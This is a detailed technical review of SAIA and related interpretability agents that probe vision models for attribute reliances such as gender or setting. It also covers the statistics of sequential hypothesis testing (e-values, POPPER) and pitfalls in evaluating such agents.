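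These three projects describe what neurons respond to and don't look for a model's mistakes. The MIT line of work came closer to finding mistakes with SAIA, an agent that looks for attribute reliance. According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), SAIA's tools are based on MAIA's, but it uses them differently. MAIA had to put each experiment into a single function, while SAIA can write several blocks of code and reuse variables from earlier experiments, such as images it generated. It can also display any mixture of text and images and run on newer VLMs such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA also tests its own conclusion before accepting it, which is more important than the other changes for addressing MAIA's confirmation bias.

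## SAIA: an agent that checks and revises its conclusions

SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, uses its description to predict how the target model will score new images, and goes back to experimenting if the predictions fail. A MAIA run, by contrast, ends when the agent judges its own description good enough. Christy Li, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented SAIA in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

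The user gives SAIA a vision model and an object, such as a vase. SAIA returns a sentence about what raises or lowers the model's score while the object stays in the picture. For example, it might conclude that a detector scores vases higher when they hold flowers.

### The two stages

The first stage works much like MAIA, but its prompt covers features that lower the score as well as those that raise it. The prompt also lists factors to consider, including the setting, the age, gender or race of any people, and the lighting and camera angle. It then gives two sample answers, one about a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and one about a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. SAIA runs experiments until it has confirmed or rejected every hypothesis on its list, then states a conclusion.

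The second stage tests that conclusion:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten image prompts that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the attribute. Other details vary within each group.
2. An image generator draws the pictures, and the target model scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the run ends. Li and colleagues set this threshold empirically.
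4. If not, SAIA gets the 20 pictures with their prompts and scores, along with the ten real photographs that scored highest, and returns to the first stage with new hypotheses.

SAIA can go through both stages up to ten times, but most runs stop after two to four rounds. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that predicted the scores best. It words a failed conclusion as confidently as one that passed, so users should check whether the final conclusion passed.

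The prompt for revising the conclusion attributes it to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent less inclined to defend it. The prompt also tells the agent to pool all the high-scoring pictures, whichever group they came from, and work out what they share. An agent that looked only at the pictures it expected to score high could easily miss an unexpectedly high score in the other group.

The test can catch descriptions that are too narrow, which the evaluation of MAIA's neuron descriptions often missed. Suppose a detector scores ties higher when men wear them, but SAIA concludes that this happens only with older men. Some pictures in the low group will then show younger men wearing ties, and those pictures will score high. The test can also catch a description that is too broad, because some pictures in the high group will score low.

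### From "educational settings" to "child interaction"

In one run the object was a teddy bear, and SAIA first concluded that the model relies on the bear being in an educational setting. Li and colleagues show six of the test pictures on their conference poster. The three expected to score high got 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and the three expected to score low got 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44.

The three educational scenes averaged 0.64 and the other three pictures averaged 0.46. This difference is in the predicted direction, so SAIA might have accepted the conclusion under a looser threshold. But one of the educational scenes scored lower than all three pictures without an educational setting. SAIA then compared the pictures and found that those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest. Educational scenes without people scored only moderately, and the surroundings made little difference when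 the bear was alone. SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to child interaction and began another round.

The original mistake is understandable because pictures of teddy bears in classrooms often include a child. The benchmark described below includes a teddy-bear detector that relies on a young person being in the picture. If that was the target model here, "child interaction" is much closer but slightly too narrow, since a child who ignores the bear would raise the score just as much. A good next experiment would compare a child holding the bear, a child looking away from it, and an adult holding it.

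A run on a suit detector followed the same pattern. SAIA first concluded that the detector relies on corporate settings, but some office pictures scored low and some pictures from elsewhere scored high. It then compared men and women in suits and concluded that the detector relies on the wearer being a man. In the next test, the example pictures of men scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and those in the low group scored between 0.17 and 0.27, a much clearer separation than in the failed teddy bear test.

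### A benchmark of planted reliances

To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models that rely on known attributes. Each combines two existing models. Grounding DINO, an object detector, scores the picture for the object, and a second model checks for the attribute. The second model is usually SigLIP, which matches images to text as CLIP does, but for age and gender it is FairFace, which estimates them from faces. If the attribute is missing, the combined model lowers the detector's score.

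The models cover 18 types of reliance: six settings, five colours, two materials, two genders, two age groups, and the object's state, such as whether an umbrella is open. Nearly half the models depend on the age or gender of a person in the picture.

A parameter $\alpha$ sets how strong the reliance is, but the paper's main text describes it inconsistently. It describes $\alpha$ as the factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing, and also states that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger reliance. Both can't be true, because multiplying a score by 0.9 barely changes it. The appendix supports the second statement. There, accuracy hardly falls while $\alpha$ is below 0.3 and collapses above 0.5 (one line lists $\alpha = 1$ as "no discount", which must be a slip). The poster gives the formula outright:

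$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,s & \text{if only the object is present} \\ \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the object detector's own score. Take a bird detector that relies on beaches, and suppose that $s$ is 0.8 whenever there is a bird:

| Picture | Score at $\alpha$ = 0.5 | Score at $\alpha$ = 0.9 |
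|---|---|---|
| Bird on a beach | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bird in a forest | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Beach without a bird | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

The reliance at 0.9 is extreme, with the model scoring a bird in a forest about as low as a beach with no bird. In the appendix, accuracy at the highest values of $\alpha$ settled between 5% and 25%, so a developer would already know from an ordinary evaluation set that something was badly wrong, but not what. The results at 0.5 are probably a better guide to how SAIA would perform on a model that people use.

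The milder setting is also harder because the scores overlap. A clear bird in a forest might have a detector score of 0.9, which the model halves to 0.45. A blurred bird on a beach might score 0.4 with no cut. The forest bird still scores higher, so even a perfect description of the reliance would predict the wrong order for these two pictures.

Building models for the test avoids a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes. Many evaluations check whether an agent can reproduce a published analysis, which its underlying language model may simply remember. Nobody had published an analysis of these 130 models. An agent could still guess some of the answers, especially since the prompt lists the main kinds of reliance and gives two sample answers, one about a colour and one about a setting. Those two kinds account for 11 of the 18 types.

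Every one of the benchmark's 130 models also has a planted reliance, so the results can't show how often SAIA reports a reliance that doesn't exist. False alarms are a concern because the prompt instructs the agent to find and describe a bias. MAIA at least found no bias in its flagpole classifier. Running SAIA on the plain object detectors, without the second model, would be an easy way to measure false alarms.

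### Predictiveness and the comparison with MAIA

The main measure is the predictiveness score. A language model uses a description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The target model scores the images, and a threshold divides its scores into high and low. Predictiveness is the share of the 20 images whose scores fall on the predicted side of the threshold. If nine of the first ten score high and eight of the other ten score low, predictiveness is 17/20, or 0.85. Random guessing would get about 0.5.

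Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- A method in the style of MILAN, which runs no experiments.
- A MAIA-style agent with the same tools and the same underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no second stage.
- Ten such agents working independently, from which the researchers kept the description with the highest predictiveness.

SAIA did better than all three at both strengths of reliance. Its average predictiveness rose over successive rounds and approached that of the correct descriptions. At $\alpha = 0.5$, its predictiveness started lower and fluctuated more in the early rounds. SAIA also needed more rounds, but its predictiveness rose by about as much in the end.

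The comparison with the single MAIA-style agent is the most useful one because it removes only the second stage. SAIA still has a built-in advantage on this measure, because it keeps working until it passes a test very similar to the one used to grade it. But the group of ten agents has a similar advantage, since the researchers picked its best description by predictiveness, and SAIA did better. SAIA also usually needed only two to four rounds, while the group used ten separate runs. So revising a conclusion after failed predictions seems to work better than starting over many times and keeping the best answer.

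It is less clear which part of the second stage helps. The 20 new pictures may give SAIA important evidence, or any instruction to doubt the conclusion and continue might have worked nearly as well. Testing an agent that is told to reconsider but sees no new scores would distinguish between these explanations.

### What the pairwise judgements add

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the true reliance and two candidate descriptions, one from SAIA and one from an alternative method, and had it choose the one closer in meaning to the true reliance. With the strong reliance ($\alpha = 0.9$), it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative. It chose SAIA's description less often at $\alpha = 0.5$.

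This measure uses the planted answer, so SAIA can't do well on it merely by passing its own test. SAIA's lead is modest, since choosing at random would give 50%. But GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were right or equally wrong, which pulls the figure towards 50%. A preference of 60% could mean that SAIA was better in 60% of cases and worse in 40%, or that it was better in 20% and the other 80% were ties that GPT-4 split evenly. Allowing GPT-4 to answer "equally good" would have distinguished these two cases.

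The figures are also less precise than they look. GPT-4 judged each pair ten times, and Li and colleagues report margins of error of 2 or 3 percentage points. If GPT-4 usually gave the same verdict on the same pair, the repeats added little, and the margin of error for 130 pairs would be about 8 points. SAIA's advantage over each alternative would then be only just distinguishable from chance, although all three comparisons favour SAIA, which is encouraging.

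### Reliances that go against stereotypes

Thirty of the models have reliances that reverse a stereotype. For instance, one apron detector responds more strongly when a woman wears the apron, and its counterpart responds more strongly when a man does. An agent that guessed "women" for both without doing any experiments would be right about only the first.

SAIA's descriptions of the reversed models were less predictive than its descriptions of the stereotypical ones, but they improved over the rounds at both strengths. Li and colleagues think the underlying model's expectations limit the hypotheses the agent considers and make it prone to confirmation bias.

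The image generator probably contributes too. When SAIA requested "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. If a tie detector relies on the wearer being a woman, nearly all such pictures will score low. SAIA has to request a woman explicitly to discover this, and may instead only vary the colour of the tie, the room and the lighting.

To study this, Li and colleagues altered SAIA's prompts for a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. They replaced "a person" with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, which makes sense because the wearer's gender then hardly varied between pictures. However, the test covered only one detector, and its reliance matches the stereotype that men wear ties.

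Image generators also have less obvious biases. According to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image draws ginger cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than an aggressive one. If SAIA used that generator to test whether a cat detector relies on calm behaviour, the pictures of calm and aggressive cats would also differ in coat colour.

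SAIA copes fairly well with cruder faults. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of its image prompts with an empty string, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed in 80% of these cases, and then ignored the bad pictures or changed its method, for example by editing a real photograph instead of generating a new one. Such faults could easily mislead MAIA, so this is useful progress. However, an unrelated picture is about the easiest fault to notice, and a picture of the right scene with the wrong person in it is more dangerous.

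### When a model relies on two attributes

A real model may rely on several attributes at once, so Li and colleagues built ten further models with two planted attributes each. Five give their full score only when both attributes are present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach. The other five use the same pairs but give the full score if either attribute is present, so a wooden bench in a city or a metal bench on a beach is enough. The table shows how many attributes each agent identified correctly.

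| Type of model | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed ("and") | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both attributes needed ("and") | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either attribute enough ("or") | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Either attribute enough ("or") | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA succeeded on four of the five "and" models (80%) and one of the five "or" models (20%). If it were equally good at both types, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. Its advantage over the MAIA-style agent on the "and" models is more convincing, since that agent had no successes there. On the "or" models, SAIA's one success against none is not evidence of a difference.

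There is still a good reason to expect "or" models to be harder, because SAIA's test can accept half of the answer. Suppose SAIA has concluded only that a bench detector prefers wooden benches, and that one in ten test pictures happens to show a beach:

| True rule | Ten wooden benches | Ten other benches | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden and on a beach | 1 scores high | 0 score high | Groups barely differ, so SAIA continues |
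| Wooden or on a beach | 10 score high | 1 scores high | Groups differ clearly, so SAIA stops |

The incomplete conclusion fails in the "and" case, so SAIA has to look for what is missing, but it passes easily in the "or" case. The one metal bench that scored high is a clue to the other half of the rule, but SAIA has no reason to investigate it once the averages are far enough apart. Li and colleagues also suggest that SAIA struggles because it stops after finding one attribute. They propose a tree-structured search that would require it to look for other attributes the model relies on.

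But stopping early can't be the main explanation for these five models, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of them. For the wooden-or-beach detector, it concluded that the model prefers "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something correlated with the real cause.

A likely reason is that changing one thing at a time works badly on "or" models. If SAIA starts from a wooden bench on a beach, changing the wood to metal leaves the score high because of the beach, and moving the wooden bench to a city leaves it high because of the wood. Each edit seems to show that the attribute it changed doesn't matter. Only a metal bench in a city would score low, and VLTest's four matched inputs would reveal this because they include that case. SAIA can write such an experiment in a few lines of code, so adding the design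 to its prompt would be worth trying.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, where nobody knew in advance what it should find. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. For a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving scenes, SAIA concluded that the detector relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

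They then checked the conclusions on real photographs, some with the attribute and some without it. This is much stronger evidence than there was for MAIA's conclusion about black Labradors. The table gives the average scores for each group.

| Model and object | Generated: with | Generated: without | Real: with | Real: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
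| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction on real photographs as on generated ones, which Li and colleagues take as strong support. That seems fair for scientists and pedestrians. For wine glasses, the gap shrinks from 0.06 on generated pictures to 0.01 on real photographs, which could easily be noise. For bikers, the gap is larger on real photographs but only 0.03 on generated pictures, far smaller than the gap in the teddy-bear examples that led SAIA to investigate further.

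None of these numbers is an error rate, because CLIP makes an error only if another label scores higher than the correct one. If a photograph of a teacher in a park scores 0.23 for "teacher", 0.20 for "tour guide" and 0.18 for "nurse", CLIP still gives the right answer. A drop of 0.02 changes the answer only when another label is that close. It is also reasonable for CLIP to score a teacher higher in a classroom, because teachers look like other adults and the room is often the best evidence of someone's job. Li and colleagues say that SAIA aims to reveal such dependencies, and leave it to users to judge whether they are harmful.

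The pedestrian result is more worrying. A detector reports an object only if its score passes a threshold that the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector would probably still find many of the pedestrians in the generated pictures without a crosswalk, where the average score is 0.33. In the real photographs without a crosswalk, the average is only 0.07. Scores can't be negative, so at most 28% of those photographs could have reached the threshold (0.07 ÷ 0.25), and the detector would have missed the pedestrians in at least 72%.

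That would be a serious failure for a car, but the missing crosswalk may not be the cause. People photographed away from crossings may be further from the camera, partly hidden or standing still. The gap is much smaller on generated pictures, which suggests that differences like these are involved. SAIA's full conclusion also mentions side views of people walking, so it combines a pose with a place. A tester could separate the two by editing the stripes out of real photographs while keeping the person unchanged, and then changing the pose at the same crossing. Counting missed pedestrians in a few hundred new photographs, matched for person size and lighting, would show whether crosswalks matter in practice.

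### Similar agents for language models

Researchers have since built and tested similar agents for language models. These agents usually explain a feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them with carefully chosen prompts. The agent's explanations were better than those a language model writes in one attempt, which agrees with SAIA's results.

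Another attempt found no benefit. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, an agent that could run experiments and refine its explanations scored 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi, an existing automatic method. Human experts using interactive tools scored only 58%. Their low score may mean that the scoring doesn't measure what makes an explanation good, or that the features are too muddled to explain well. The result is therefore weak evidence against experimenting agents, but it shows that their advantage can depend on the test.

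*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 research tasks of this kind. The best agents came close to experts at finding features that separate a concept from similar ones, but were far behind at using features to steer what the model writes. They could design comparisons that ruled out false candidates, but they often misread the measurements. SAIA has some protection against this because its conclusion has to pass a numerical threshold, however the agent interprets the images. But when a conclusion fails, the agent still has to work out why, and a misreading could misdirect the next round.

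## How a loop can confirm a false hypothesis

A test loop searches for whatever the target model seems to get wrong, so it will sometimes settle on a group of images that the model got wrong by chance. The results that led the tester to the hypothesis will then seem to support it.

### Ten images and twenty hypotheses

Suppose a detector misses four of ten stop signs partly covered by snow. The observed failure rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 12% to 74%. Even that range is reliable only if the tester chose the hypothesis and the number of images before seeing any results.

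In a loop, the tester usually picks a hypothesis because of its results. Suppose the tester tries twenty conditions with ten images each, and the true failure rate is 10% for all of them. Any one condition has a 1.3% chance of producing four or more failures. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0128)^{20} \approx 0.23$$

Nearly one search in four would therefore turn up a condition that looks at least four times as bad as it is. The tester would probably pursue that condition and forget the other nineteen.

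Counting the images that suggested the hypothesis causes a similar error. Suppose a tester looks through a detector's misses, notices three with snow on the sign, and retrieves seven more snowy signs, of which the detector misses one. The total is again four misses in ten. But the first three were bound to be misses, because the tester was looking only at misses. The miss rate on the new images alone is one in seven, which is consistent with a rate of 10%.

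### Fresh images and a fixed number of them

The simplest remedy is to test the hypothesis on new images, with the sample size fixed in advance. For example, the tester could retrieve 40 new images of snowy signs and accept the hypothesis if the detector misses at least eight signs. A condition with a true miss rate of 10% would pass this test about 4% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 30% would pass about 94% of the time. If the detector missed 16 signs, the confidence interval for the miss rate would narrow to about 25% to 57%.

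The 4% chance holds no matter how many conditions the tester tried earlier, as long as only one goes on to the fresh test. If five harmless conditions go on, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%, and the tester would have to require ten misses instead of eight to keep that chance below 5%.

The tester also needs to decide which images fit the hypothesis before seeing the model's output. Someone who expects snow to cause failures might re-examine three images the model got right and decide they don't have enough snow to count, which raises the failure rate from four in ten to four in seven. AdaVision makes this easy to do by accident because it shows each image beside the model's output, though Gao and colleagues scored its final topics on new images. When Johnson and colleagues checked their students' hypotheses, they wrote a guide to what counted as a match and labelled up to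 40 matching photographs for each. This is a good practice to copy, although even 40 photographs leave a wide margin of error. If the detector gets half of them right, the interval for its accuracy is about 34% to 66%.

### Evidence that a tester can check after every image

A fixed sample can be wasteful. If the detector misses the first six snowy signs, there is little reason to test another 34. But a tester can't keep checking an ordinary p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is false, and stop when it falls below 0.05. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the tester checks whether it is higher. One check after 20 images gives a false alarm about 4% of the time, while checking after every image raises this to about 9%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false alarm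 becomes certain if there is no limit on the number of images.

They describe tests that avoid this problem in searches like AdaVision's, where earlier results decide what to test next. In the simplest, the tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test the claim that the failure rate is at most 10%, the tester can compare a rate of 10% with one of 30%. A failure is three times as likely at 30% (0.3 ÷ 0.1), so each failure multiplies the score by 3. A pass is slightly less likely (0.7 ÷ 0.9), so each pass multiplies it by 7/9. As soon as the score reaches 20, the tester rejects the claim and concludes that the failure rate is above 10%.

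| Failures in ten images | Total after ten images |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 69 |
| 6 | 267 |
| 7 | 1,029 |

Four failures in ten fall just short of 20. The tester can continue, and one more failure would bring the total to 54.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains how to interpret the total as a gambler's money, which shows why stopping early is safe here. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to leave at 20 dollars and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit applies to the whole game, so the tester can check the total as often as they like and stop at any time. (Statisticians call the limit Ville's inequality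 and the total an e-value.) The method is quite old, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this kind of test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test without the rule for accepting the original claim.

Being free to stop means the test needs more evidence to reject the claim. In a test fixed at ten images, four failures would have been enough at the usual 5% level, because a 10% failure rate produces four or more only 1.3% of the time. The multipliers, which the tester has to choose before seeing the results, also determine which failure rates the test can detect. With 3 and 7/9, the total tends to shrink if the true rate is below about 19%, so a real but moderate problem would usually go unnoticed. Multipliers of 2 and 8/9 would work down to about 15%, but they build up evidence more slowly.

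With twenty hypotheses, each needs its own total and the threshold rises to 400. Each hypothesis then has at most a 1 in 400 chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among the twenty to at most 1 in 20. Six failures in ten would no longer reach the threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe an alternative in which the tester multiplies the results from every group into a single total and keeps the threshold at 20. A total that reaches 20 is evidence that the model fails too often on at least one group, but it doesn't identify which. This method is therefore more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for repairing it.

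In either version, the tester must name a group before each test and draw the image at random from that group. AdaVision's adaptive search doesn't draw at random, but a tester could use it to find the hypothesis and then start a new total at 1 on random images of snowy signs.

A total that never reaches the threshold also doesn't show that the model is sound. Zhou and colleagues add a second test for declaring that a model has passed, and prove that passing means the model is sound overall only if the search can find any failing group that exists.

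### POPPER: sequential tests run by an agent

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this kind of test into an agent called POPPER. The user supplies a hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". A design agent proposes something measurable that should hold if the gene has no such role, a relevance checker discards unsuitable proposals, and an execution agent writes and runs the analysis. This yields a p-value, which POPPER converts into a multiplier:

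$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. The published example matches $\kappa = 1/2$, which makes the multiplier $1/(2\sqrt{p})$. The first experiment on ZAP70 found nothing ($p = 1$), which halved the total to 0.5. The second found a correlation with $p = 0.0088$, which multiplied the total by 5.3 to give 2.67. After four rounds the total was 30.78. Huang and colleagues accepted a false-alarm rate of 10%, which set the threshold at 10, so POPPER classified the hypothesis as validated.

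They measured false alarms by shuffling the columns of their data so that no real relationship remained. The table shows how often each version still detected one, on a collection of hypotheses from six fields and on two sets about genes.

| Version | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
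| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

POPPER's error rate stayed close to the 10% limit, and it detected 58% to 64% of the real relationships. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine results that assumes independent experiments and a fixed stopping point, went well over the limit. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, POPPER had error and detection rates similar to those of nine computational biologists and worked almost ten times as fast.

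But the mathematics only works if the agent's experiments are sound. With the same formula and a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-alarm rate on the interleukin-2 set was 78%. Misread p-values caused 36% of the failures, more than any other problem, and in another 17% the experiment didn't follow logically from the hypothesis.

POPPER works on tables of data, and these experiments didn't involve vision models. With images, the logical link between hypothesis and experiment could easily break. A detector unaffected by snow should miss snowy and clean signs equally often if the scenes are otherwise alike. If the generated snowy scenes are also darker, the detector may miss more signs because of the darkness, and the total evidence for "snow" could rise towards the threshold even if the tester followed the rules carefully.

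### A refuting result written down in advance

A tester can also write down, before running a test, which result would count against the hypothesis. To do this, the tester has to look for a test that could produce such a result. The right test depends on how the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the detector actually misses stop signs with anything covering part of them:

| Hypothesis | What is wrong with it | Images that can expose the error |
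|---|---|---|
| Signs partly covered by snow | Too narrow | Signs covered by mud or leaves |
| Covered or damaged signs | Too broad | More images that fit, such as dented signs |
| Signs in snowy streets | Only partly overlaps the truth | Clean signs in snowy streets, or muddy signs in summer |

A tester who believes the first hypothesis could retrieve a thousand more snowy signs without discovering the mistake. An agent is likely to do much the same. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), twelve language models tried to identify a hidden category by looking at three examples and proposing further sets of three. The examples were misleadingly specific, so if the category was "animal", all three might be vertebrates. The models identified between 12% and 75% of the categories, and those that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess did much worse. The best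 model proposed such examples in only 27% of its tests.

Trying to refute a guess works well in this game because the game leads players to start with guesses that are too narrow. If a guess were too broad, the useful examples would be those that fit it. The result is still relevant to vision agents, since MAIA also tends to write narrow descriptions and its developers admit that it suffers from confirmation bias.

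*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game with number rules and found that language models also tended to choose tests that would confirm their guesses. For models that reason at length before answering, prompts adapted from psychology, such as one to try the opposite of the last example, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For models that answered directly, the prompt to try opposites raised the rate from 19% to 25%, while a prompt to track two complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

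A stricter procedure would require the model to write down, before testing, what result would refute its hypothesis. Neither experiment did this. For the snow hypothesis, the tester might write, "If the detector misses at least eight of 40 signs covered in mud, the problem isn't specific to snow." Without that number, a tester who sees nine misses could dismiss them as too few to refute the hypothesis.

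### When the same model writes and grades the test

Fresh images protect against lucky results but not against a mistaken assumption built into both the hypothesis and the test. Suppose a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, but an agent concludes that it relies on offices. The language model that proposed this hypothesis then writes ten prompts set in offices and ten set elsewhere. If it associates offices with businessmen, the office pictures will show mostly men, and the detector will score them higher. The test will then support the wrong conclusion, and using a thousand pictures would make the evidence look even stronger. If the language model also judges the outcome, it is unlikely to notice that the two groups differ in gender as well as setting.

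SAIA avoids part of this problem because the scores come from the target model, so the agent can't just declare success. The test prompts are the weaker point. The main text of *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SAIA's underlying model, as their writer, but the appendix names GPT-4o. Using a different model would give some protection, but the two models could easily share stereotypes.

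SAIA also has an advantage because its stopping test has the same form as the predictiveness score that later grades it. The comparison with the best of ten independent agents partly answers this objection, because choosing the best of ten descriptions substantially raises that method's score by chance. If all ten descriptions were really 70% predictive, the best would score about 85% on a set of 20 pictures. SAIA still did better than the best-of-ten method, so lucky selection probably doesn't explain its lead.

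But the ten agents used the same language model and image tools as SAIA and were graded with the same kind of test, so SAIA's better results provide no evidence about the assumptions they all share. The comparison with the planted reliances is better evidence about those assumptions, and SAIA's lead there was much smaller. A tester who wants more independence could balance men and women in both groups and have a person write the test prompts. Using real photographs would also remove the image generator's biases, though not those of whoever selects the photographs.

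### Memorised and subjective reference answers

Comparing an agent's conclusions with those of human experts brings in answers from outside the loop, but it may not solve the problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, whose authors include several of SAIA's developers, tried this with language models, not vision models. It used six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a particular task. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 experimented on each component and described its role. Another language model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the roles in the published analysis.

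The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. But it did no better overall than a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and couldn't run follow-up experiments. This could mean that follow-up experiments add little, or that the comparison doesn't measure their benefit well.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. Researchers had described one component as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so the team checked 150 examples and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. Scoring against the published label would penalise an agent that correctly rejected it.

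Claude had also memorised at least one of the analyses. It could list the components and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the same analysis. The memorisation was hard to spot from the results because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper and got some of the answers wrong. For another task, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one without any experiments.

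The team then mixed increasing amounts of shuffled data into the experimental results for the memorised task. Performance barely changed at first but fell sharply once more than 70% of the data was shuffled. The agent was therefore using its experiments to some extent, since shuffling would not have affected its performance if it had relied on memory alone.

The same check would be easy to run on a vision agent like SAIA. A tester could shuffle the target model's scores among the images before the agent sees them. If the agent still concludes that a husky classifier relies on snow, the conclusion probably came from its language model's training data, which covers the well-known finding that image classifiers can rely on backgrounds.

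### Recreating the trigger in a new context

Another approach is to check whether a supposed cause produces the same failure in other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out computer tasks, such as writing code and analysing data, but doesn't test vision models. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report. One explanation might be that the agent tends to stop once it has the answer. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that also require a calculation and a saved file but differ in other ways, for example by using a database instead of a spreadsheet. If the agent again stops without saving, the explanation gains support.

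ProbeAgent tested 119 explanations in this way:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in none of the siblings | 48 |
| It recurred in at least two-thirds of them | 20 |
| It recurred in fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

For 48 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, the failure didn't recur at all, and only 21% of the 94 met the standard. An explanation based on a single failure may therefore be wrong even when it sounds sensible. Some of the 48 may still be right, since a sibling can fail to reproduce the real trigger or the error may happen only occasionally.

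The standard can also be too easy to meet. ProbeAgent runs each sibling up to three times and counts the error as recurring if it appears even once. Suppose an agent forgets to save its work on 20% of all attempts, whatever the task. With three siblings and three attempts at each, this error would meet the two-thirds standard almost half the time, even though the supposed trigger did not cause it. Testing siblings without the trigger would provide a control.

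ProbeAgent is also partly circular, because GPT-5.6-sol builds the tasks, reviews them, explains the failures and judges whether two failures match. The reviews are useful, since they rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed the automatic checks. But people who inspected 20 of the finished environments found a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format in six. In a separate check, two annotators accepted 90% of the failure descriptions assigned to 30 failures, which supports the descriptions of what went wrong more than the explanations of why.

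The idea should transfer well to images. If snow on a stop sign causes a detector to miss the sign, the failure should recur with other snow-covered signs, on other streets and with other cameras. The tester would also need matching photographs of signs without snow as a control.

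## Depth and cost compared: people, automated search and agents

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between a person with a tool like AdaVision, an automated search and an agent like SAIA. The published results are hard to compare because they are in different units. AdaVision's users collected topics, VLTest collects failing image-text pairs, and SAIA returns one sentence per object.

### What counts as depth and cost

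Depth is how far a search gets from a first failure towards a description of when and why the model fails. Four things make it observable:

- how many times the search revises a hypothesis in light of results
- how specific the hypothesis becomes
- whether the search tests a cause by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone
- whether it finds failures that need several conditions at once

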